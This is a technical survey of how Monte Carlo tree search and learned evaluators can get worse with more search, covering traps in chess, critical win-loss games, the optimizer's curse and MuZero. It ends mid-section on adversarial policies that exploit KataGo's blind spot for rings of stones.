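Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) backs up averages, so the calculations of Beal and Nau, which follow errors through maxima and minima, do not apply to it. Averages are slow to reflect one strong reply among many harmless ones, and in some artificial games averaging makes a large search choose worse moves than a small one. Most of the research uses *UCT* (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), the standard form of MCTS, which selects moves with the UCB1 formula.

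### One refutation among thirty replies

Suppose White can play A, which is worth 0.5 on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, or B, which leaves Black 30 replies. After 29 of them, White's position is worth 0.8. The thirtieth wins for Black, so B is worth 0. Suppose the evaluator returns these values on every visit. Minimax sets B to 0 once it has examined all 30 replies. After visiting each reply once, MCTS gives B an average of 0.77, because a single zero barely lowers the mean of 30 numbers.

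The selection formula then sends more and more visits to the refutation, but it still sends some to the other 29 replies for exploration. With *c* at 1, the visits are roughly as follows.

| Visits to B | Visits to the refutation | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 13 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 126 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 739 | 0.21 |

B's average does not settle below 0.5 until B has had about 280 visits, and a program that stops before then will probably play the losing move. With *c* at 0.4, the search concentrates sooner, and 47 visits are enough. But a low *c* is dangerous when the refutation looks harmless at first, because the search may not return to it for a long time.

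In *Game-Tree Properties and MCTS Performance*, Finnsson and Björnsson call moves like B *optimistic moves*. These moves look excellent as long as the opponent misses the refutation. They also point out that when the opponent has such a move, the program may use simulations, or even a turn, to prevent something that was never a threat.

### Shallow traps in chess

In chess, the opponent often has to find several strong moves in a row, and a search can overlook any of them among the alternatives. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied the extreme case, in which a single mistake loses by force. A player is *at risk* if some legal move would let the opponent force a win within *k* plies. The position after that move is a *level-k trap*. A minimax search of *k* + 1 plies from the position before the mistake always finds the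 trap.

To measure how common shallow traps are in chess, they examined 200 grandmaster games and 200 semi-random games, in which a chess program chose two thirds of the moves and the rest were random. After 47 plies, the player to move was at risk from a trap of level 5 or less in about 12 per cent of the grandmaster games and 15 per cent of the semi-random games. They found traps at every stage of the game they checked. Traps are rare in Go until late in the game, because the result depends on territory across the whole board and a game seldom ends abruptly.

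The researchers then ran UCT on positions with traps, letting it search as many positions as minimax would need to find the trap. They set *c* to 0.4, which had worked best. On their scale, −1 is a certain loss, so the trap move should score close to −1.

| Level of trap | UCT's score for its best move | UCT's score for the trap move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | +0.020 | −0.012 |
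| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | +0.011 | +0.004 |

UCT ranked the trap move lower each time, but at levels 5 and 7 by 0.01 or less, possibly because it had hardly visited the trap. So Ramanujan and colleagues started the search from the trap position and gave UCT ten times the effort minimax needed. The score for the level-3 trap soon went to −1. The scores for the deeper traps stayed above −0.15, although some runs at level 7 eventually found the win.

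In the level-7 trap, UCT spent nearly 95 per cent of its time on positions more than seven plies down, some of them 20 plies down. This failure is almost the opposite of the horizon effect, because UCT searched far beyond the depth of the winning line but missed it by spreading its visits over other moves. The table covers only one position per level, and these programs had no neural network to suggest the winning replies. Still, the results help explain why early MCTS programs did so well at Go and so badly at chess.

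### Adding minimax back

One remedy is to run small minimax searches inside MCTS. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), these hybrids avoid shallow traps that plain MCTS can overlook, but the gain depends heavily on how deep the small searches go and when they run.

Another option is to keep the selection rule but replace the averages with minimax values. Ramanujan and Selman (2011), in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning*, tried this in kalah, which they call Mancala, with an evaluator that counts captured stones. The two versions played about equally well when each search examined 500 positions, and the minimax version gained an advantage as the searches grew. Averaging was better when random playouts supplied the estimates and a position had few visits. This makes sense because a single playout is too noisy to trust, while a reasonable evaluator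 is informative on the first visit. Whether minimax values would also work better with a neural network remains open, because Silver and colleagues favoured averaging to cancel the network's errors.

In the worst case, MCTS can take far longer to correct itself than it would take to search the entire tree. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) analyses a single-player chain of *D* decisions. At each step the player can stop and collect a reward or continue. Stopping immediately gives 1 − 1/*D*, each later stop gives slightly less, and never stopping gives 1. The early rewards draw the search away from the end of the chain. Suppose the search uses AlphaZero's selection formula with an exploration constant of 4 and a uniform prior. For 20 decisions, the paper's bound then works out to 2<sup>256</sup> simulations, or about 10<sup>77</sup>, before the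 search first reaches the best outcome, whereas searching the entire tree would take about a million steps. (The number printed in the paper is even larger, apparently because natural logarithms were used where the formula has base 2.)

In all these cases, MCTS starts with the wrong answer and is slow to correct it, whereas in lookahead pathology a larger search tends to choose a wrong answer where a smaller search had found the right one.

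### Critical win-loss games

Nguyen and Ramanujan investigated in 2024 whether UCT can be pathological in this sense. They needed games large enough for long searches, with a known correct answer at every position. In Pearl's board-splitting game, a program can find the correct answer only by working back from all the final squares, which limits the size of the board. Their *critical win-loss games* avoid this limit by fixing the result first and growing the tree down from the root.

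Every position is a win for one of two players, Max and Min. If the player to move has lost, the position is a *forced node*, and every move leads to another position that this player has lost. If the player to move has won, it is a *choice node*. One of its moves, chosen at random, is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the others loses it with probability *γ*, the *critical rate*. When *γ* is 0, every move from a choice node keeps the win, and when *γ* is 1, only one does. The idea refines an earlier one in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2010), which extended Pearl's game with moves that a player must find.

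Since the rules for growing the tree are so simple, one can calculate what share of positions Max wins at each depth. With *b* moves per position, the average share of moves from a choice node that keep the win is

$$k = 1-\gamma\left(1-\frac{1}{b}\right)$$

Let *f<sub>n</sub>* be the share of positions won for Max at *n* plies. If Max is to move at that depth, the share one ply further down is *kf<sub>n</sub>*, because Max keeps only a fraction *k* of the wins. If Min is to move, the same reasoning applies to Min's wins, and the share becomes *kf<sub>n</sub>* + 1 − *k*. Starting from a position that Max wins with the move, this gives

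$$f_{2d} = \frac{1+k^{2d+1}}{1+k}, \qquad f_{2d+1} = k f_{2d}$$

(The formula printed in the paper differs slightly and exceeds 1 at the root, but it has the same limits.) As depth increases, the shares approach 1/(1 + *k*) where Max is to move and *k*/(1 + *k*) where Min is.

With two moves per position and a critical rate of 1, *k* is one half and the limits are 2/3 and 1/3. These limits hold below both winning and losing moves. The following counts are for a root where Max has one winning move and one losing move.

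| Plies below the move | Player to move | Positions | Won for Max below the right move | Won for Max below the wrong move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Min | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | Max | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Min | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Max | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | Min | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | Max | 32 | 22 | 21 |
| 6 | Min | 64 | 22 | 21 |

At every depth, the right move leads to exactly one more won position than the wrong move, while the number of positions doubles with each ply. A search that visits everything down to nine plies below each move finds ten extra wins among 1,023 positions, a difference of about 0.01 in the average. Noise in the evaluator or a partly searched last level can hide a gap that small. Minimax with perfect evaluations would choose correctly at any depth, so averaging loses the information here.

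The gap between the two shares shrinks by a factor of *k* with each ply, so we can estimate it for other games. With 30 moves per position, the gap three plies below the move is 0.14 at a critical rate of 0.5, but only 0.002 at 0.9.

### What the theorem requires

A normal UCT search does not visit everything to the same depth. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that it will do so if the exploration constant is large enough. When the critical rate is 1 and the search has a budget of *N* positions, they show that UCT is pathological, even with a perfect evaluator, if

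$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

The proof compares two moves with different numbers of visits. Their averages lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. With *c* this large, the exploration bonus for the less visited move always exceeds that difference. The search therefore evens out visits across the tree and fills it level by level, and the averages below right and wrong moves converge.

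The condition requires a constant of about 330 at a budget of 100, and more than six million at a budget of 100,000. By comparison, Ramanujan and colleagues used 0.4 for chess, and the best value in the kalah experiments was 2.5. The theorem therefore shows that pathology is possible, but at settings nobody would use. If the constant stays fixed as the budget grows, the older proof by Kocsis and Szepesvári still holds, and UCT eventually finds the best move.

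### Experiments at ordinary settings

The experiments are better evidence, because pathology appeared at much lower exploration constants than the theorem requires. The main games were 50 plies long, so searches seldom reached the end. Nguyen and Ramanujan varied the critical rate, the number of moves per position, the evaluator and the exploration constant, and generated 500 games for each combination. In each game, UCT chose a move with budgets of 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 iterations. They divided the share of correct choices at each budget by the share at 10 iterations, so a result below 1 meant that extra search had made the choices less accurate.

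They modeled the evaluator's errors on data from chess. They recorded Stockfish's evaluation, without any search, of about 100,000 positions from random play and as many from strong play, and labeled each position a win or a loss by the sign of the score from a 20-ply search. The scores for wins and losses formed two distributions, which overlapped considerably. Whenever UCT reached a new position in an artificial game, it received a score drawn at random from the distribution that matched the position's true value.

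At a critical rate of 1, UCT was pathological at every setting tested. The result was the same in games of 200 and 2,000 plies, and largely the same with evaluator errors from Othello instead of chess. At a rate of 0.9, pathology was clearest with many moves per position and high exploration constants. At 0.5, it almost disappeared. This pattern agrees with how fast the averages converge at each rate. A small search relies on positions near the root, where right and wrong moves differ most, and a larger search dilutes that information with positions further down.

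When Nguyen and Ramanujan replaced the noisy scores with the true values, pathology remained only at high exploration constants. So at ordinary constants, pathology requires both an unforgiving game and an imperfect evaluator. Alpha-beta search also became pathological in these games, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above. This fits the local-similarity explanation, since a high critical rate means that neighbouring positions often have opposite values. It fits the granularity explanation less well, because these evaluators returned many distinct values.

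UCT showed hardly any pathology in Pearl's game, where minimax does badly. One possible reason is that averaging does not harm an evaluator that counts ones. The share of ones on a board is the average of the shares on its two halves, so averaging over a complete level returns the estimate for the whole board. The boards were also small, at most 20 plies with two moves per position, and the researchers suspect that UCT fails only in larger, more complex games.

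### How unforgiving is chess?

Nguyen and Ramanujan estimated critical rates in chess to connect the model to a real game. They took positions 10 and 36 plies into the game, about 20,000 for each combination of stage and style of play, and searched each to 20 plies with Stockfish. They estimated a position's critical rate as the share of moves that change the sign of the score, excluding one move that keeps the result. The rate was above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 per cent of the positions. By 36 plies into the game, most positions had rates either above 0.9 or below 0.1.

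These figures probably overstate how often a chess player has only one good move. The method has no category for draws and counts any advantage, however small, as a win. If the best move keeps White a tenth of a pawn ahead and the other 29 leave Black a tenth ahead, the rate is 1, although no move loses the game. Positions like this are common after ten plies of strong play.

A game can also contain unforgiving positions without being unforgiving throughout. In the model at a rate of 1, a player who blunders gives the opponent a win, but the opponent can keep it only by finding the single correct move on every turn. In chess, a player who blunders a queen usually loses to almost any sensible reply. Kaindl made a similar point about minimax, arguing that most positions in a full search follow a stupid move and are no longer close. The large group of chess positions with rates below 0.1 supports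 his argument. Nguyen and Ramanujan suggest that chess could be divided into subgames with high and low rates, but their measurements don't show whether unforgiving positions follow one another for long enough to make an average misleading.

The evaluator is another simplification, since its scores are as noisy deep in the tree as they are near the root. Ramanujan and Selman reproduced the minimax pathology that Nau and colleagues had reported in modified kalah, and it vanished when they made the evaluator more accurate at deeper positions. In ordinary kalah, deeper minimax searches always played better. Nobody seems to have tested UCT in critical win-loss games with an evaluator that becomes more accurate with depth. Such an evaluator could not remove every case of pathology, because pathology at high exploration constants persists even with perfect evaluations.

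### Larger searches with neural networks

Nguyen and Ramanujan left open whether UCT is pathological in any real game and whether another selection formula would prevent it. Later work by Braun (2026), *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, bears on both questions, though its purpose was to train a strong player efficiently. Braun trained an AlphaZero-style network and tested the finished version against Stockfish 13, varying how much it searched. The engine selected moves with PUCT, using the network's policy prior and an exploration constant of 1.5.

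| Searches per move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|
| None (policy prior only) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

Each estimate comes from 100 games and has a margin of roughly 50 points either way. The two largest searches also ran several simulations in parallel, which can slightly weaken play, so the table may understate the benefit of the extra search. The gains shrink as the search grows, but playing strength shows no sign of declining. The prior is one likely reason, because it concentrates visits on a few moves in each position and keeps the tree far from the even spread that the theorem assumes. More search could still do harm in a minority of positions without showing up in an average over whole games, just as minimax pathology can occur in some chess endings even though deeper search strengthens play overall.

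In one clear case, from video games, a program with a neural evaluator played worse when it searched more. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, does not know the rules and searches with a learned model that predicts the consequences of each action. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) reports that more simulations improved its play in Go and in Gomoku, a game of getting five stones in a row, and made no difference in Pong, where it already scored perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, it got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

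The paper's tentative explanation is that errors in the learned model build up over long sequences. During training the model predicts only five steps ahead, and for the video games its predictions deteriorate badly beyond that. Averaging removed much of the error in the values in Go, where the errors ran in both directions, but made almost no difference in Pong, where they leaned the same way. Convergence of the kind found in critical win-loss games is probably not the cause, because the video games have no opponent.

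## How search amplifies the errors of a learned evaluator

MuZero played some video games worse after searching more, probably in part because of its learned model. But a program that can simulate its environment exactly may also do worse when it searches with a learned evaluator. This is surprising because a short proof shows that looking further ahead limits the harm an evaluator's errors can do.

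### The case for depth

The proof applies to problems in which an agent collects a reward at every step, and a reward *t* steps away counts for *g*<sup>*t*</sup> of its value, where the *discount* *g* is slightly below 1. Suppose the agent can simulate its actions exactly and its evaluator is never wrong by more than *e*. The agent looks *h* steps ahead, adds the rewards on each path to the estimate at its leaf, takes the first action of the best path, and searches again.

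Only the leaf estimate can be wrong, and by the time it reaches the root its error has shrunk to at most *g*<sup>*h*</sup>*e*. Taking a maximum can't enlarge that limit, so the score of every first action is within *g*<sup>*h*</sup>*e* of its true value. At worst, the search overrates the action it picks by this amount and underrates the best action by as much, so one choice costs at most 2*g*<sup>*h*</sup>*e*. The agent faces the same risk at every later step, and the discounted sum 1 + *g* + *g*² + … equals 1/(1 − *g*). The total loss is therefore at most

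$$\frac{2g^h e}{1-g}$$

With *g* = 0.99 and *e* = 0.1, the limit is 19.8 for one step of lookahead, 12.1 for 50 steps and 2.7 for 200. If rewards never exceed 1 per step, an agent can collect at most 100. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) analyses a more general case, in which the simulator is also imperfect, to show that some kinds of error affect lookahead less than one-step choice.

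A deeper search can lose more than a shallower one even when its upper bound on the loss is smaller. For example, an agent might lose 1 point with a one-step search, where the bound is 19.8, and 3 points with a 50-step search, where the bound is 12.1. The bound also uses the same *e*, the evaluator's largest error on any position, for every search depth. If the evaluator is accurate to 0.01 on positions one step away but only to 0.1 on positions 50 steps away, the same reasoning limits the loss to about 2 for the one-step search and 12.1 for the 50-step search. Chess and Go normally have no discount, so a leaf's error can reach the root at full size from any depth.

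### Picking the most overrated leaf

Brian Sheppard pointed out that a chess program searching for the highest score also selects for errors, and this applies to any choice between estimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed the same problem for business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showing that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is right on average.

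Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, at least as high as its true value. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate minus its true value is therefore at least as large as the same difference for the best option, which averages zero.

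The effect grows with the number of options. If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed noise, the best-looking of three is overestimated by 0.85 standard deviations of the noise on average. The average overestimate is 1.54 for ten options and about 3.2 for 1,000. Real differences between the options reduce it. When three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time. When they are spaced two apart, it is 0.21 and the best option is chosen 92 per cent of the time. The overestimates of 0.54 and 0.21 come from Smith and Winkler (2007), *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, because a programming error had made the originally published values far too small.

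The curse is consistent with the bound. Suppose the errors are spread evenly between −0.1 and +0.1, so that *e* is 0.1, and all leaves are equally good. With four actions per step, a one-step search picks the highest-rated of four leaves, and a five-step search picks the highest-rated of 1,024. On average, the chosen leaf is overrated by 0.06 in the first case and 0.0998 in the second. The deeper search's error is almost always close to the largest the bound allows.

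If the search overrates every first action equally, it still chooses correctly. The trouble starts when some actions lead to more leaves, or to noisier ones. Suppose action A leads to 10 leaves and action B to 1,000, and A's leaves are truly better by half a standard deviation. The backed-up scores average 2.0 for A and 3.2 for B, so the search usually picks B. (A verifier that picks the best of many answers from a language model is exposed to the same effect.)

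An opponent can make the root value too low, because minimax takes the lowest estimate among the opponent's replies. If White has 30 moves, Black has 30 replies to each, and all 900 leaves are equally good, the root value is about 1.2 standard deviations too low. A single agent choosing among the same 900 leaves would get a value about 3.2 standard deviations too high.

A losing move is easier to recognise when the opponent has several refutations, because the search needs to judge only one of them correctly. Learned evaluators weaken this protection because they tend to misjudge similar positions together. If the evaluator misjudges one position in ten, a losing move with three refutations looks safe one time in a thousand when the errors are independent, but one time in ten when they always occur together.

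Smith and Winkler's remedy is to mix each estimate with a prior estimate, giving noisier estimates less weight. Ben-Haim objects that the necessary probabilities are hard to obtain. The remedy also has no effect on a search's choice of leaf if all the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, because it shrinks them all by the same factor. It can change the decision only if the program has information about which estimates are less reliable.

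### Leaves outside the training data

A learned evaluator is most accurate on positions like those it was trained on. An agent that has learned to play well encounters few positions that follow bad moves during training, but a search that tries every action generates many of them.

Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021), in *Improve Agents without Retraining*, added search to agents already trained on Atari games with Rainbow, an algorithm that learns a value for each action in each state. Normally the agent takes the action with the highest value. The researchers instead used an exact simulator to try every sequence of actions up to a fixed depth, and applied the agent's values only at the leaves. In many games the score fell, sometimes to the level of random play. The drop was largest at a depth of one.

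They give an example from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The ball is falling and the agent should move left. Its values for the current state correctly rank left first. After one simulated step, however, the state reached by moving left has the lowest estimated value, so the search moves right. During training the agent nearly always moved left in such situations, so its estimate for the resulting state is accurate, and it is low because the agent is about to lose. The agent rarely reached the states that follow the other actions, and its estimates for those lie closer to the average, which is too high, so they exceed the accurate estimate for moving left.

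The one-step search agreed with the original agent in only 18 per cent of states in Breakout and 1.96 per cent in Frostbite. Choosing uniformly at random among the 4 actions in Breakout and the 18 in Frostbite would have matched the agent about 25 and 5.6 per cent of the time. Noise alone would not push agreement below these rates, so the search tended to reject the action the agent had learned most about.

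To correct this, Hallak and colleagues subtract a penalty from every first action other than the agent's usual one. They estimate reliability from the *Bellman error*, which is the gap between the value of an action and the reward plus the value one step later. For a perfect evaluator the gap is zero. If *δ<sub>o</sub>* is the error for the usual action, *δ<sub>e</sub>* the average for the others, *A* the number of actions and *d* the depth, the penalty is

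$$g^d\left[\sqrt{\ln A}\,\bigl(\delta_e\sqrt d-\delta_o\sqrt{d-1}\bigr)-\frac{\delta_e-\delta_o}{\sqrt 8}\right]$$

The formula estimates how much more the optimizer's curse inflates the unfamiliar branches than the familiar one. The researchers found that *δ<sub>e</sub>* was about 1.5 times *δ<sub>o</sub>* in Breakout and twice *δ<sub>o</sub>* in Frostbite. At a depth of two, the part in brackets is then about 1.1 times *δ<sub>o</sub>* in Breakout and 2.8 times in Frostbite, the game where plain search did the most harm.

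With the penalty, scores rose steadily with depth in every game. At a depth of four, they were more than double the original agent's scores, and in BeamRider about five times as high. Plain search did as well only in Asteroids. This is good evidence that unreliable leaves caused the damage, since the simulator, the evaluator and the depth stayed the same. But the researchers also multiplied the penalty by a constant and tried several values for it, so the results don't confirm the size of the correction the formula predicts.

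Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, found the same problem in MuZero. They replaced its MCTS with a breadth-first search, which tries all actions in turn, and gave the search the true simulator. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, has five actions, so a five-step search tries each action once and picks the one with the highest value. This search did much worse than following the policy prior with no search. MCTS avoided the collapse because the prior sends most visits to actions the agent would normally take, where the values are more accurate.

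### Errors in the model

When the agent also has to learn how its environment works, the simulated future may be wrong before the evaluator scores it. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the one-step bound to this case. In the earlier example, the limit rises from 19.8 to 29.9 if the model's rewards are off by at most 0.001 and its probabilities for the next state by at most 0.001 in total. Small errors in the model have this large an effect because each one can send the agent to a state of very different value.

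A longer plan gives errors more chances to affect the result. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) studies agents that estimate a model from limited data and then plan perfectly with it. An agent may plan with a discount factor lower than the true one, which makes it look less far ahead. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a horizon of about 10 steps, and 0.99 to about 100.

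Their bound on the loss has two parts. The first measures the loss from ignoring distant rewards. If rewards are at most 1 and the true discount is 0.99, this part is 90 when the planning discount *γ* is 0.9 and zero when *γ* is 0.99. The second measures the loss from the inaccurate model and contains the factor 1/(1 − *γ*)², which is 100 times larger at 0.99 than at 0.9. More data shrinks the second part, so an agent with more data can benefit from planning further ahead.

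Jiang and colleagues explain this as overfitting, or fitting a rule to accidents in the data. With a planning discount of zero, an agent takes the highest immediate reward, and the model's predictions about later states can't affect its behaviour. As the discount rises, more policies could be optimal, depending on what the model predicts. In a problem with 10 states and 2 actions, the number can reach at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. The agent then has more ways to choose a policy that fits its model's errors.

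They tested the idea on 1,000 random problems of that size with a true discount of 0.99. On average, the best planning discount was well below 0.99 and rose with the amount of data. They found a similar pattern with UCT in RockSample, a standard problem in which a robot collects rocks. UCT had an accurate simulator, but a limited number of simulations gives only a rough estimate of the future. An intermediate depth always scored best, and the best depth increased as simulations rose from 5,000 to 100,000. Since model accuracy can vary within a single problem, *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) trains an agent to predict the accumulated model error around each state and to plan fewer steps ahead where that error is large.

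Hamrick and colleagues measured where MuZero's search is useful. They trained versions of the program on eight tasks, including video games, simulated robots and Go on a small board. The versions differed in what they used search for. In the table, 0 per cent is the score of an untrained policy and 100 per cent is the score of the full program.

| Use of search beyond a single step | Median score |
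|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| To compute training targets | 68.5% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both, and to choose actions in the final test | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from search during training, and searching more in the final test didn't reliably help. In the seven tasks other than Go, agents trained with 10 to 50 simulations per action and tested with 625 had a median score 4.7 percentage points below that of the standard program. The learned model was only partly responsible, because larger searches raised the median score by only about 2 points even with the true simulator.

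Hamrick and colleagues also tested agents in unfamiliar mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game, which helps separate the two kinds of error. Rewards fell sharply beyond 125 simulations when the agents searched with the learned model, but only began to decline at 3,125 when they used the true simulator. An exact model therefore delayed the harm without preventing it, so the remaining errors must have come from the value network or the prior.

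In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) compared the rewards MuZero's model predicted for sequences of actions with those the real environment gave, using two simple control problems and Breakout. The model was generally too inaccurate to evaluate a policy well, and it got worse the more a policy differed from the one that had collected the training data. This limits how far planning can improve on existing behaviour, since a much better policy is likely to be unfamiliar. Like Hamrick and colleagues, they found that the prior reduces the effect of these errors by keeping MuZero's search near familiar actions.

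### Training on search results

Search can also improve the evaluator. The program searches from a position and trains the network to predict the backed-up value. If the leaf values were wrong by at most *e*, the new target is wrong by at most *g*<sup>*h*</sup>*e*, so errors should shrink with every round of training.

The evaluator's errors don't shrink to zero, because a network never fits its targets perfectly. If each round of training adds a fitting error of up to *f*, the total error can settle as high as *f*/(1 − *g*<sup>*h*</sup>), where *g* is the discount factor and *h* is the number of steps each target looks ahead. With *g* = 0.99 and *f* = 0.01, this is 1.0 for one-step targets, 0.10 for ten-step targets and 0.025 for 50-step targets. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) proves a similar result without a discount. If a task lasts *H* steps and the program computes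 values *h* steps at a time, adding an error of up to *ε* each time, the final policy loses at most 2*Hε*/*h*. Longer searches help because errors build up over a shorter chain of estimates.

These limits assume *f* stays small everywhere, but the optimizer's curse can keep pushing the targets in one direction. Suppose four actions are always equally good and the network's estimates have fresh independent noise of 0.1 each round. The highest of the four estimates exceeds the true value by 0.103 on average. One-step training copies this excess into the next round's estimates, where the next maximum adds to it. With a discount of 0.99, the overestimate builds up to about 10. The example is extreme, but it shows how errors that average zero can turn into a large bias.

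Real experience can correct overestimates, because an agent that overrates an action will tend to take it, receive less reward than it predicted and lower its estimate. Underrated actions don't get the same test, because the agent avoids them. The most persistent errors are therefore likely to be underestimates and errors about situations the agent never reaches.

Hallak and colleagues also trained agents with search from the start, so that the evaluator learned from the states the search led to. The table shows scores for agents that trained for two days on the same hardware, next to published results for the same learning method without search.

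| Game | No search | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | 1,664 | 2,093 | 2,613 | 4,794 | 17,929 |
| Breakout | 377 | 385 | 581 | 420 | 620 |
| Ms. Pacman | 2,398 | 1,644 | 2,923 | 3,498 | 4,021 |
| Space Invaders | 1,132 | 675 | 1,602 | 2,132 | 2,550 |
| Video Pinball | 163,720 | 229,129 | 244,052 | 442,347 | 345,742 |

Searching to depth 4 scored higher than not searching in every game, even though the deepest searches were so slow that those agents saw only about a thirtieth as many frames. Scores did not rise monotonically with depth in Breakout and Video Pinball, although the paper describes the scores as doing so. The scores for depths 2 to 4 are the better of two training variants, so the optimizer's curse inflates them slightly.

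One variant trained the network on the search's backed-up value, and the other used the ordinary one-step target. Training on the backed-up value gave the higher score in 7 of 15 comparisons, including all three in Space Invaders and none in Asteroids. So the clearer benefit in these experiments came from letting the search choose the actions, which changed the experience the network learned from.

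A training target can correct an error only if it contains information that the network lacks. If a network rates every position in a chess fortress at +5, a search that stays inside the fortress returns +5, and training on that value reinforces the error. AlphaZero's value network trains on the final result instead, so a series of drawn games would pull the estimate towards zero. For video games, MuZero's value targets combine real rewards from a number of steps with a search value at the end. The more steps of real reward a target includes, the less it depends on the network's existing estimates.

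The policy prior can preserve errors too. If a move's prior is so low that the search never tries it, its training target is zero, and its next prior will probably be lower still. AlphaZero adds random noise to the priors at the root during training so that the search occasionally tries such moves.

Even accurate evaluation of the current policy guarantees little about performance after many rounds of improvement. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025), which proposes a constraint on the policy in planning with a learned model, restates the standard bound for a program that alternates between evaluating its policy and improving it. If every evaluation is accurate to within 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99, the bound allows an eventual loss of up to 1,980, which is uninformative when the agent can collect at most 100. Practical programs do far better than this, but only in the situations that their own play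 produces. A Go program trained on games against itself can keep misjudging a type of position through any number of rounds, and the error can go unnoticed until an opponent steers the game there.

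## Blind spots that more search does not remove

A *blind spot* is a class of positions that a learned system misjudges systematically. Averaging over many leaves can reduce random evaluator noise, which differs from leaf to leaf, but it cannot remove a blind spot, because the network makes the same error at every leaf that contains the pattern. Search can correct the error only by reaching positions where the pattern has been resolved, for example after a capture. The policy prior largely determines how soon the search reaches those positions, and it is often wrong in the same places as the value estimate because both come from the same network and training games.

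### How many simulations a neglected move needs

The PUCT formula gives a rough estimate. Suppose a program has spent nearly all of its *N* simulations on one favourite move, whose exploration bonus is by now close to zero. Another move has a prior of *p* and no visits, and the program assumes that its value is lower than the favourite's by *D*. The bonus for the unvisited move is *cp*√*N*, so it gets its first visit when this exceeds *D*:

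$$N \approx \left(\frac{D}{c\,p}\right)^2$$

On a value scale from −1 to +1, take *D* = 0.5, *c* = 1.5 and *p* = 0.001. The first visit then comes after about 111,000 simulations. With a prior of 0.01 it comes after 1,100, and with a prior of 0.0001 after 11 million. (Programs differ in the value they assume for an untried move, and some let *c* grow slowly during the search, which brings the visit forward.)

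One visit to the move is rarely enough. If the network also misjudges the position after the move, the move still looks worse by *D*, and PUCT divides its exploration bonus by one more than its number of visits. The *n*th visit therefore takes about *n*² times as many simulations as the first. In the example, ten visits take 11 million simulations and a hundred take 1.1 billion. If the correct line contains a second neglected move with the same numbers, the search must visit the position before that move 111,000 times to try it once, which takes about 10<sup>15</sup> simulations from the root.

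The calculation changes when the program evaluates its position as winning whatever the opponent plays. All the opponent's moves then look about equally bad, and PUCT divides visits among them roughly in proportion to their priors. If the opponent must find four moves in a row, each with a prior of 1 per cent, about one simulation in 100 million follows the whole line. The low priors keep visits away from this line, whereas plain UCT can miss shallow traps because it spreads its visits too widely.

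### A ring of stones

The best-documented blind spot is in KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Like AlphaZero, it learns by playing itself, and its policy prior can compete with top professionals even without search.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling the last of them.

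*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports that KataGo misjudges groups that form a closed ring. In a typical game, its opponent builds a small group in one quarter of the board. The group looks dead by normal standards, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join up into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or more, the opponent surrounds the ring from outside and then captures it. In one game, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move until move 189, and would then have won by a huge margin. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

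Wu's explanation is that information about liberties travels round the ring inside the network, and the network cannot detect when that information has returned to its starting point. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea by changing a stone or two so that the ring was no longer closed, while leaving the best move and the safety of every group the same. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. This is good evidence that the ring itself triggers the error, but it doesn't show that the cause is repeated counting of liberties.

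### Training an attacker

The researchers were not looking for this particular weakness. They found it by training a second program, the attacker, on games against frozen copies of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, and when it searched, it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its internal weights. They first trained the attacker against an early version of KataGo with no search, then against stronger versions, and then raised KataGo's search budget in steps to 131,072 visits per move (a visit is one simulation).

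The first attacker won by inducing KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers blocked that trick with a fixed rule and trained a second attacker, which learned to capture rings of stones. Training it took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. The second attacker reached only a novice's rank on a public server, and an amateur among the researchers beat it.

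The table gives its results against the strongest KataGo network of the time, without the rule about passing.

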